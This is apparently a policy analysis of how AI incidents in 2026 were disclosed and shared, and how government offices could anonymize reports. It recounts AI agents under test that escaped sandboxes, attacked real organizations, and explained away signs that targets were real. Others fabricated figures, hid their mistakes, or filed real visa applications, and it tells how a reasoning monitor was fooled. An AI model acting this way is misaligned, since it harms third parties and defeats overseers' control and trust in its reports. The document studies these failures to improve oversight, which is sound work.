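The news that an AI agent had broken into Hugging Face was public from July 16, but a developer could easily have taken the break-in for the work of criminals. Anthropic began reviewing its own tests only after OpenAI announced, five days later, that the agents were OpenAI's own models under test. The cause of the break-in seems to have prompted the review more than the break-in itself. But five days is a short time, and Anthropic might have started anyway once Hugging Face published its longer report.

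### The incident that the first search missed

The first search was fast but incomplete. Anthropic used AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did, but the agents missed a set from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found these in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. The prospect of an outside investigation had thus helped to uncover a fourth incident, which took place in January and was recorded in the missed transcripts. Anthropic described the incident in a longer assessment in September.

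Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and a Claude model then reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. All four came from tests that Irregular had built, which suggests that the main gap was in that supplier's test environments, something any other customer of Irregular's would want to know.

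By September, Anthropic also no longer attributed the incidents mainly to operational failure. It now thought the models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet. Its researchers had replayed the most worrying run from several points and edited what the model, Claude Mythos 5, could see. When they made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but it still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

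In July, Anthropic had also been somewhat reassured that its newest model stopped on its own after identifying its target as real. When researchers replayed that run, the model usually continued the attack. It may have stopped the first time by luck, like the "spurious successes" in the research on learning from failure.

Anthropic said it made the early mistake partly because it wanted to disclose quickly. A developer can report both quickly and accurately by publishing twice, as Anthropic did. A single confidential report would have been less useful. If California's 15-day deadline had applied, that report would have been due by August 8, and it would probably have contained the first explanation.

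### Meta and the UK AI Security Institute

On August 5, Meta announced that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a test. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that had given the model internet access, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. Reuters' *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) quotes Meta calling the case similar to those other companies had reported.

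This closely resembles the running example, in which two developers have the same gap because they use the same supplier. But it is unclear how Meta came to find its incident. Someone there may have read Anthropic's post of July 30, or Irregular may have warned its customers directly, as it had known about the problem since July 27 and was doing its own investigation. A supplier can warn every customer with the same flaw without publishing anything, and a government office that had received a confidential report could ask it to do so.

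The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered its incident independently. On July 28, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a system running a cybersecurity test. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on August 4, describes 122 runs of the test. In 10 of them, agents went beyond the limits of the exercise and took 19 actions aimed at real people and organizations. An Anthropic model took 17 of these actions and an OpenAI model took two. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities and tried to persuade a volunteer programmer to accept harmful code, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

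The agents did this between July 25 and 28. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face incident days earlier, and Anthropic had already stopped its own cybersecurity tests but hadn't yet said so publicly. OpenAI's public warning therefore didn't prevent another incident, even at an organization that specializes in these risks. In AISI's defence, that warning was about models escaping from a sealed environment, whereas AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. AISI later admitted that it hadn't reconsidered this decision quickly enough as models improved. It is now checking its past tests for similar behavior.

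The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned that the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI incidents came from different failures, and that anyone who treated them as the same would choose the wrong remedy. The differences are easy to see side by side:

| Organization | How the models reached the internet | What would have helped most directly |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | They broke out through unknown flaws | Stronger isolation |
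| Anthropic and Meta | A supplier's misconfiguration left a connection open | Checking the supplier's environment before each test |
| AISI | AISI had allowed it | Limits on what agents could do with the access |

An aggregated summary that counted all of these as "unauthorized actions on the internet" would have hidden which of the three repairs to make.

### Lessons beyond the search

Developers also used one another's accounts to change how they test and monitor new models. Anthropic built tests that recreate parts of its own incidents, and it based one partly on OpenAI's. In the test that recreated the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic could start its search knowing little more than that OpenAI's models had escaped, but to build a test from OpenAI's incident, it had to know something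 about how the attack had unfolded.

Readers of both companies' accounts can also compare their remedies. OpenAI found that a program that reads models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. It now requires this kind of monitoring when it trains or tests its more capable models with access to tools. Anthropic tried similar monitors on its own incidents and found that they would have missed the worst one, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. A developer that had read only OpenAI's account might rely too heavily on such monitors.

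The accounts also point to a common cause: models behaved worse when they couldn't solve their task. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. AISI's instructions sometimes made its exercise look impossible within the rules. Two of Anthropic's three July incidents began when a model had trouble reaching its simulated target. OpenAI has since begun training models to stop safely when a task is broken, and Anthropic now tests how models behave when a task has no permitted solution. Readers of the three public reports could see this pattern without help from a central office.

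A company can also fail to learn from its own warning signs. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents exchanging messages without permission and reaching the internet. The managers who dealt with a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant this was. Their staff removed the flaws they knew about and rebuilt the affected system by July 8, but agents reached the internet again the same day. No confidentiality rule prevented the team from telling the managers, so even a perfect system for sharing reports between companies would not have solved this problem.

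It is harder to tell whether any of these changes have prevented incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, describes changes made in the month after the incidents, including closer monitoring and stricter requirements for outside testing companies. These address the right problems, but to measure their effect, researchers would need the number of incidents per thousand test runs before and after the changes.

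### Outside investigators

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, investigated how OpenAI's models had behaved in the Hugging Face incident. They published their report on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's. METR also signed an agreement to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, and AISI said it intended to bring METR in as well.

If all three investigations go ahead, METR will have seen confidential records from two competing developers and a government tester. This would make it an unusual intermediary, since it is neither a regulator nor an industry association. It could notice that two companies had made the same mistake, even if neither could show its records to the other. Its agreement with Anthropic initially runs for eight weeks, gives METR access to transcripts from before and after the incidents, and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information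 with METR.

METR needs a developer's invitation to investigate an incident, while the federal agency that investigates train wrecks does not need one from the railroad. Developers decide which incidents METR sees and negotiate the terms. A company with something embarrassing to hide could decline, so we probably learn more from these investigations about developers that are already fairly open.

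### OpenAI's rules for publishing incidents

OpenAI's next important change followed a disclosure by outside researchers. On September 4, a team led by a group called the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had written to a German wiki for software developers. The team found about 17,000 posts on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't made the episode public and promised rules for reporting such behavior, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The researchers could reconstruct what had happened from the wiki's public edit history, but most incidents don't leave such a record.

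OpenAI published the rules on September 16, in OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. As Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, describe the process, any employee can flag a suspected case. OpenAI's safety and alignment teams review it and put it on one of three tracks:

| Track | When OpenAI publishes |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Within 6 business days |
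| Minor investigation | Within 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, usually for complex cases involving third parties | No fixed deadline; OpenAI may issue an initial notice |

OpenAI's framework favors publication even when a case's significance is uncertain. An employee who thinks OpenAI should publish a case can appeal to senior leaders if colleagues disagree. OpenAI can still delay details for legal or security reasons, and it makes the final decision itself. It says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators, which suggests that the current ones depend a good deal on judgment.

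The fixed deadlines mostly apply to cases that stay inside OpenAI. The first developer in the running example would probably be on the slowest track, because its model logged in to a stranger's server. There is good reason for the delay, since the server's owner may need time to repair it before attackers read about the flaw. But incidents that reach other people's systems are the ones other developers most need to hear about. Anthropic needed only a short account to begin its search in July, so the initial notice could solve much of this problem if OpenAI uses it routinely.

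OpenAI published six cases along with the framework. All of them came from unreleased models or training runs, according to *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026). In one, a model looking for earnings figures used a leaked password-like key it had found online, then made up the numbers when it still couldn't find them. In others, models left themselves instructions to hide mistakes, or uploaded files to public websites. OpenAI said it had observed the cases in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest to October 2025. If both are right, at least one case went unnoticed for more than four months.

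By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The growing total doesn't mean that OpenAI's models were getting worse that autumn, since most of the incidents were months old and the company was now looking for them and had a process for publishing them. Better reporting can make safety look worse, as it did at the US railroad whose recorded incidents rose after it began to protect workers who reported them.

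Constantin quotes OpenAI as saying it published because decisions about AI development need evidence that people outside the companies "can examine for themselves". In July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, had said that no company would solve AI safety by "working in secret", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Both statements, from companies on opposite sides of the same break-in, are arguments against reporting only to government. But a company can end a voluntary policy whenever it wants. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that voluntary disclosure has its limits and that expanding the law would be a more durable solution.

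Anthropic announced in September that it too was setting up a regular process for publishing findings about its models' behavior, with criteria for what to report and when. Developers may be copying one another's disclosure practices as well as learning from the incidents. OpenAI had by then confirmed safety talks with Anthropic and Google, so either OpenAI or Anthropic could have had the idea first.

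### Disclosures that came late

Other incidents took much longer to come out. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". On July 28, OpenAI had said that its review had found nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face break-in. That could well be true and still leave out the Medicare breach, because a reassuring statement can depend heavily on where a company sets the threshold.

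Google's delay of nearly two months in disclosing the Gemini break-ins, which Fischer and Presta reported, is harder to defend. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI all published accounts of their own incidents the same summer, so Google could see what its competitors were doing, but their openness evidently wasn't enough to make Google open too.

Anthropic also missed or was slow to report some incidents after its July review. The false tip to the Philadelphia police went undetected until late September, even though the company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts by then. It had looked for signs of internet access and reported only incidents as severe as the four it already knew about, so the tip may have fallen outside the search or below the severity threshold. Such reviews tend to find more incidents of the kinds a company already knows about.

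The 20 visa applications that a model filed on a real government website resemble the July incidents, in which models attacked real systems during what was meant to be an exercise. The first search covered only cybersecurity tests, so it presumably couldn't have found the visa applications. A search based on a broader lesson, such as "check every practice environment for access to real systems", might have found both.

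A company that saw the White House task force's stern response to the visa applications might report its next incident sooner. It might also conclude that the companies that come forward are the ones that get criticized, as Arnold and Llerena feared.

### Did publication make the difference?

The cases came to light in very different ways:

| Case | First made public | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
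| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | July 16 | Hugging Face detected the break-in |
| Three Anthropic incidents | July 30 | Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure |
| AISI's test | August 4 | AISI's own security monitoring |
| Meta's model | August 5 | Unclear |
| OpenAI's agents on the German wiki | September 4 | Outside researchers |
| Fourth Anthropic incident | September | Anthropic gathered records for METR |
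| Google's Gemini | After nearly two months | A newspaper asked Google for comment |

Another developer's disclosure clearly prompted the discovery of only the three Anthropic incidents and, indirectly, the fourth. The evidence for those is good because Anthropic named OpenAI's disclosure as the reason for its search, began two days later, and looked for the same kind of event.

Coincidence is an unlikely explanation. Irregular's tests had been producing incidents since January, so Anthropic had overlooked them for about 26 weeks. Even if it had a 50% chance of noticing them by itself in that time, its chance in any given week would have been under 3% (1 − 0.5^(1/26) ≈ 0.026). A company benefits from appearing quick to learn, and Anthropic pointed out that it had found its incidents through a "proactive review", but it would have had little reason to credit a competitor falsely.

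This is better evidence of vicarious learning than a regression on railroad accidents, because the company explained why it acted, but it is much weaker evidence of how often such learning happens. Nobody knows how many other developers read about the Hugging Face incident and searched their records. Some may have found nothing, and others may have found something and not disclosed it. There is also no comparison group, because every developer heard about the incident.

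Publicity may also have mattered more than information. OpenAI was under heavy pressure to explain itself, and Anthropic could expect the same if one of the three organizations traced a break-in to it. A day before the Hugging Face disclosure, OpenAI had described an internal model that behaved so badly that the company temporarily took it offline. According to the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI kept this off its official account because it worried about seeming to promote itself. Anthropic cited only the Hugging Face incident as the reason for its review. The two disclosures are only roughly comparable because that incident was far more serious, but Anthropic's response fits the finding that railroads improved more after accidents with more press coverage.

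Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and was reconstructing what had happened when OpenAI got in touch, so it might eventually have publicly identified the models even if OpenAI had reported only to a government office. In Anthropic's own incidents, however, the two organizations it reached hadn't noticed anything and so had nothing to announce. A rule that keeps developers' reports confidential does the most damage in cases like these, where the developer may be the only one that knows about the incident.

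If OpenAI had told only a government office, and Hugging Face had never found out whose models were responsible, the office could still have sent every developer a one-sentence warning to check whether models in their sealed tests could reach the internet. That would have been enough for Anthropic to find its incidents, if it had taken the warning as seriously as it took the news about OpenAI. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests within two days of that news, but it might have waited until the current round of testing was over before acting on an unsigned notice about an unnamed company.

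## Anonymizing AI incident reports without losing the lesson

A government office that sends developers an anonymized incident report has to keep them from working out whose incident it was. This is harder in AI than in aviation because thousands of crews fly similar aircraft, but only a handful of companies train the most advanced models. A detail such as a date or a model's size may fit only one company.

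### From six candidates to one

The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum's sharing pilot are a realistic list of candidates: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Suppose the incident could have happened at any of them, and readers learn one detail at a time. The counts are invented.

| What readers know | Companies that still fit | Chance of guessing the right one |
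|---|---|---|
| A model reached the internet during a test | 6 | 17% |
| An outside company built the test | 4 | 25% |
| The model was unreleased at the time | 3 | 33% |
| The developer had run more than 100,000 such tests | 2 | 50% |
| The developer stopped its tests on July 23 | 1 | 100% |

A competitor can guess better than the public which company an anonymized report describes, because it can rule itself out. If only two companies fit the description and it is one of them, it knows the report is about the other.

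Each detail that fits only half of the remaining companies halves the number that a report could be about. With six companies, three such details are usually enough to identify one (6 ÷ 2³ = 0.75). With the nearly 800 US railroads, it would take ten (800 ÷ 2¹⁰ ≈ 0.78). A notice about an AI incident can include one or perhaps two such details without identifying the company, so they should be ones that other developers need.

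Even a bare count of incidents can reveal who reported them if very few companies could have done so. In January 2026, LawAI knew of only two developers that California's law covered. If those were the only two and the state published a total of three incidents, a developer that had reported one would know that its competitor had reported the other two.

Readers may also be able to identify the company from information outside the notice. Journalists might ask all six companies whether the incident was theirs. If five deny it and one declines to comment, removing the name has achieved very little. The office could ask every developer to refuse comment on all anonymized notices, but the five innocent companies would have good reason to deny involvement.

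Before sending a notice, the office could ask a few outside experts, or a language model, to guess the developer. If the guesses are right much more often than one time in six, the draft needs fewer details. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymized data. That research mostly concerns personal data, where each person is usually one of far more than six candidates.

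### The July 2026 lesson at four levels

We can test this on a lesson from Anthropic's July incidents, in which the company believed a test environment was offline when it had a working internet connection. Here is how that lesson might have reached a second developer at each level of visibility, again with invented counts.

| Level | What the second developer reads | Could it begin a look-back review? |
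|---|---|---|
| Count in an annual summary | Developers reported 11 incidents this year. | No |
| Category | In three incidents, models entered outside systems during cybersecurity tests. | Yes, if it is already worried enough to look |
| Anonymized case report | A developer believed that a cybersecurity test environment was offline, but it had an internet connection. Models used it to enter real organizations' systems, and nobody noticed for months. Check your own environments, including any that suppliers built, and search past transcripts for contact with outside addresses. | Yes, the same day |
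| Full named report | The same, with the names of Anthropic, its supplier Irregular and the models, and an account of each incident | Yes, and it could ask Irregular about its own tests |

A developer that reads only a count of incidents wouldn't know which records to search or what to search for. It would also have to wait, because California's first annual summary is due no earlier than January 2027, more than five months after Anthropic found its incidents.

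The category gives a developer about as much information as Anthropic had when it began its own search, which was little more than that another company's models had escaped from a test. But the category has to be narrow, because "loss of control" might cover both a model that broke into a server and one that sent the police a false tip, and a developer would search for those in different ways. Anthropic's first search was limited to cybersecurity tests, which made it thousands of times smaller than its later one. Mentioning cybersecurity tests would hardly narrow down which company had the incident, since presumably all six run them.

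The anonymized case report adds that the developer was wrong about its own environment. This matters most to readers who would otherwise assume they have nothing to search because their tests are offline. The report also indicates roughly how far back to look. Exact dates would help the search only a little more and could easily identify the developer.

The most useful detail missing from the anonymized version is the supplier's name, which in the running example would lead the second developer straight to the gap. The office could name the supplier and not the developer, but readers would then know that the developer is one of the supplier's customers. The supplier could avoid this by warning its customers directly. It may not want to advertise its mistake, though, so the office should ask for a list of the customers it has warned.

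To keep developers from ignoring an unsigned notice, the office could ask each of them to reply within two weeks, saying whether it has searched and whether it found anything. The office would then know whether the lesson had reached developers. The agencies that ran most of the older systems never found this out.

### Which facts explain an incident, and which identify the developer

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes three kinds of information an investigator needs to find the cause of an incident: activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the tools the agent used. The first two columns below follow the paper's analysis. The other two are a judgment about how much each fact would reveal if the office sent it to six competitors.

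| Fact | What it helps explain | Does it identify the developer? | What a notice could contain instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model name and exact version | Whether other incidents involved the same system | Yes | Nothing, or a broad description |
| Prompts and task instructions | Whether the instructions were vague or contradictory | Sometimes, from the wording | A paraphrase |
| The model's written reasoning | What it noticed and why it went ahead | Possibly, from its style or the names of internal tools | A summary of the main steps |
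| Tools and permissions | How the model was able to act | Only if the tools are the developer's own | The type of tool and access |
| Training methods and recent changes | Why the model tended to behave this way | Often, and they may be trade secrets | The general finding |
| Times and dates | The order of events | Exact dates often do | Intervals, such as "two hours later" |

These substitutions preserve most of the explanation when the cause lies in the test environment. Engineers elsewhere can check a network connection without knowing which model used it. Causes in training are harder to share. Ezell and colleagues discuss an update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025. OpenAI thought the problem might have come from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial. Other developers could learn from that explanation without the company's name, but they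 would need details of the changes to know whether they were about to make the same ones.

The GPT-4o example also shows a limit of anonymization. Users had seen the model's flattery for themselves, and no editing can hide the developer in such a case. Anonymization works best when outsiders have noticed nothing, as when Anthropic's models broke into three organizations and two of them were unaware of it.

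Naming the company doesn't guarantee a useful report. In 2025, researchers found that a malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant reveal private data, a flaw known as EchoLeak. Planted text caused it, so it wasn't a misalignment incident as defined here, but the reporting problem is the same. The public advisories named the product and described what happened, but left out the logs, the model's reasoning and the changes Microsoft had made to its defences, so Ezell and colleagues couldn't tell exactly why the safeguards had failed. An engineer might have learned more from an anonymous account that included those details.

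Ezell and colleagues recommend that the incident report include the exact model version and redacted logs, and that the developer keep the full logs for investigators who ask for them. This suits a report to an investigator. An office that wanted to inform competitors would need a third, shorter document that also leaves out the model version.

The reporting template by Sidhu and colleagues would need similar editing before the office could forward a completed form. Its required fields include the reporter's affiliation, the model's name and version, and the dates when the incident began and was detected, any of which could identify the developer. But two of the template's features would improve an anonymized notice. First, reporters mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown. If Anthropic had marked causes the same way, readers would have had a useful warning about its first explanation.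 Second, an ID number links the first report to later corrections. The office would have to check linked notices together, because they could jointly identify a company even if no single notice did.

The template also fits many of the 2026 incidents poorly. Its list of intended uses includes hiring, medical diagnosis and facial recognition but not safety testing, so a developer reporting the July incidents would have had to tick "other". The accompanying monitoring guidelines cover only systems already in use.

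### Five ways to pass on a lesson

An office with a well-edited notice still has to decide when to send it and to whom. This table compares the main options.

| Mechanism | Speed | Reach | Risk of identification | Antitrust and liability | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral recipient that edits reports | Days to weeks | Everyone it notifies | Moderate | Little antitrust risk; its files may need protection from lawsuits | Nobody, in principle |
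| Prompt alert | Hours to days | Everyone on the contact list | Low if it contains only a check to run | Ignoring it may count against a developer later | Developers without a known contact |
| Delayed or batched release | Months | Everyone | Lower, if several developers contribute | Little antitrust risk; delay doesn't prevent lawsuits | Anyone who has the same accident first |
| Peer-only sharing | Days | Members | High among members | Antitrust rules, contracts and liability all matter | Non-members, most deployers and the public |
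| Regulator's recommendations | Weeks to years | Everyone the regulator covers | Very low | Little antitrust risk; ignoring them may count against a developer | Foreign companies and those below the legal threshold |

A neutral recipient can be combined with any of the other methods, since somebody has to question the developer and edit the account. As in aviation and rail, it should have no power to punish the reporter. But it would hold every developer's full reports, which would be far more valuable to thieves than any single notice. *AI Security Priorities* warns that anyone who builds such a system should protect it as a high-value target. The recipient also needs good engineers. Ezell and colleagues worry that confidential data will go only to parties such as regulators, who may be unable to analyse it in depth. They suggest partial public releases or regular reports on trends so that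 outsiders can check whether the private analysis leads to anything.

Prompt alerts are the fastest option because they require little explanation. An alert could include a request for developers to test whether their sealed environments can reach the internet and, if they can, to search old transcripts, without mentioning any incident. A later notice could explain the cause once investigators are surer of it. *AI Security Priorities* also favors speed over completeness because AI changes so fast that information about a vulnerability may be out of date within months.

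An alert has to go to someone who will read it. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI wrote to a general public inbox when it finally told the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI later apologized and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. A list of named security contacts at each developer and agency would be easy to set up and would keep alerts from going to general inboxes.

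Publishing reports in batches hides each developer among others, but it also delays them. If the office publishes every three months, a report waits about 45 days on average. By then, a developer that wants to check how its agents behaved for customers may find that the relevant logs no longer exist. Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for only 30 days by default. Developers apparently keep their own test records for longer, since Anthropic could still search transcripts from January in August 2026.

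Batching reports also hides a developer's identity only if several companies contribute, and it protects occasional reporters much better than the one that reports most. OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October 2026. If a batch contained those and six from other companies, a reader who guessed OpenAI for every case would be right 76% of the time (19 ÷ 25).

### Sharing among peers

Inside a small group, anonymity matters less because members can agree on what they may do with a report. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement permits nine uses, including finding security gaps in a member's own systems, so it would probably allow a look-back review. However, some misalignment incidents may not fall into any of the agreement's three categories (vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities). A model's skill at escaping could count as a worrying capability and the gap it used as a vulnerability,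 but an agent that files real visa applications by mistake doesn't clearly fit either category.

OpenAI and Anthropic were both in the pilot in July, yet Anthropic credits OpenAI's public disclosure with prompting its own search. This is only weak evidence against the pilot, because OpenAI went public just two days after it discovered what its models had done. A private channel is more useful when a company needs weeks before it can publish.

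Sharing only among peers leaves out more companies than the Forum's list of members might suggest. xAI, one of the two developers LawAI could identify as subject to California's law, wasn't in the pilot. The Forum says it wants to bring in other frontier companies and explore sharing with governments.

An information-sharing and analysis center, or ISAC, could have a wider membership. Banks, hospitals and energy companies already use such centers to exchange warnings about cyberattacks, and *AI Security Priorities* proposes one for AI. In its AI Action Plan, the White House told three federal bodies to set one up, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In February 2026, a senior official at the cybersecurity agency CISA described it as the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*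 (2026). In July, the government announced a group that would bring AI developers together with providers of essential services, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Both plans concern cybersecurity, so they might well cover a gap in a test network but not a training method that encourages models to exploit it.

A third plan comes from industry. In August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose more than 120 members include Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (Axios, 2026) reports that members would have to disclose certain incidents involving agents and preserve detailed records. Cybersecurity Dive reports that they would also have deadlines, such as 72 hours to notify customers. The draft covers near misses and calls for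 independent governance so that no single vendor controls the findings.

The SAFE draft's most promising idea for anonymity is to publish reusable tests, detection rules and reference configurations (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). For the July lesson, this could be a short program that tries to reach the internet from inside a supposedly sealed environment and raises an alarm if it succeeds. The second developer could run it without knowing that anyone had had an incident, and keep running it after the engineers who remembered the notice had left. But Jacob Krell, a security executive quoted in the article, points out that agents' failures are often behavioral and leave no signature to match. A program can find an open connection more easily than it can find a model's tendency to ignore evidence that a target is real.

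Antitrust risk depends on what members exchange. Advice on sealing a test network probably poses little risk, but sharing release dates or agreeing to postpone a product might. Those details also tend to identify the developer, so removing them helps with both antitrust and anonymity. Liability is harder to address, because a plaintiff who correctly guesses which company a notice is about could ask a court to make that company hand over its records. Anonymity makes that less likely but can't replace legal protection.

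### Proposals for mandatory sharing

Voluntary groups can't make anyone contribute. GovAI's brief of September 2026 asks policymakers to change the reporting laws instead, with seven recommendations:

- Make developers report near misses as well as incidents.
- Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
- Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases.
- Make it easier to tell whose agent did something.
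- Specify which data developers must preserve.
- Try out safe harbours for early and candid reports.
- Require developers to plan repairs, check that they make them, and make sure that lessons reach the rest of the industry.

The last recommendation addresses the gap in government-only reporting most directly, because it covers both passing on the lesson and acting on it. Several of the others would affect anonymity. Reporting near misses would help protect it by adding more cases to each batch, perhaps from more companies. The rule on preserving data would keep look-back reviews possible. Better attribution of agents would make anonymity harder to protect. With it, Hugging Face would have learned sooner whose models had broken in, which is good for victims, but a victim that knows the developer's name can publish it.

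The Frontier Model Forum objects to broad reporting duties because it thinks too many reports would bury the serious ones and near misses usually belong in voluntary channels. It also fears that companies will share less with one another if sharing triggers a duty to report to government. The concern about volume is reasonable, but an office could ask for a short form for near misses and investigate only a few. The concern about sharing is better founded, but lawmakers could address it by basing the duty on the incident itself, so that warning a competitor doesn't change a company's obligations.

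*AI Security Priorities* ranks information and incident sharing as the second most important of its proposals, based on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts. Three of its authors, including one of its two senior authors, work for Irregular, the company that built the tests in Anthropic's and Meta's incidents. They disclose that their employer could profit from the agenda, mainly through its recommendations on testing and auditing. A sharing center might circulate reports about Irregular's mistakes, so their support for sharing isn't obviously self-serving. But suppliers like Irregular would have an interest in how the center treats them, so developers and suppliers shouldn't be the only ones who write its rules.

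The agenda also notes that some members will read everyone else's reports and contribute none, as the economic models predict. It suggests charging fees and making access depend on contributions. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* goes further and proposes that developers pay a deposit and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. For example, a developer that deposited $50 million might recover $10 million a year over five years. But a developer that files no reports may be hiding incidents or may have had none. The office could judge good faith by things it can check, such as whether the developer kept its logs, ran the searches requested in alerts, and let an investigator inspect a sample.

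The same proposal includes liability protection for developers that report incidents. A safe harbour should probably only prevent the report itself from being used against the developer. If it also covered the incident, the owner of a server that a model broke into could lose the right to compensation because the developer had reported the break-in.

Even a mandatory US system would miss developers abroad. A Chinese developer, for example, might have the same gap in its test network as the first developer. According to Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026), the United States has proposed to China a notification mechanism for AI incidents that could affect national security. An incident like the first developer's might not be serious enough to qualify, and the Chinese government would still have to pass the warning on. A public notice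 with the names removed could reach the Chinese developer directly.
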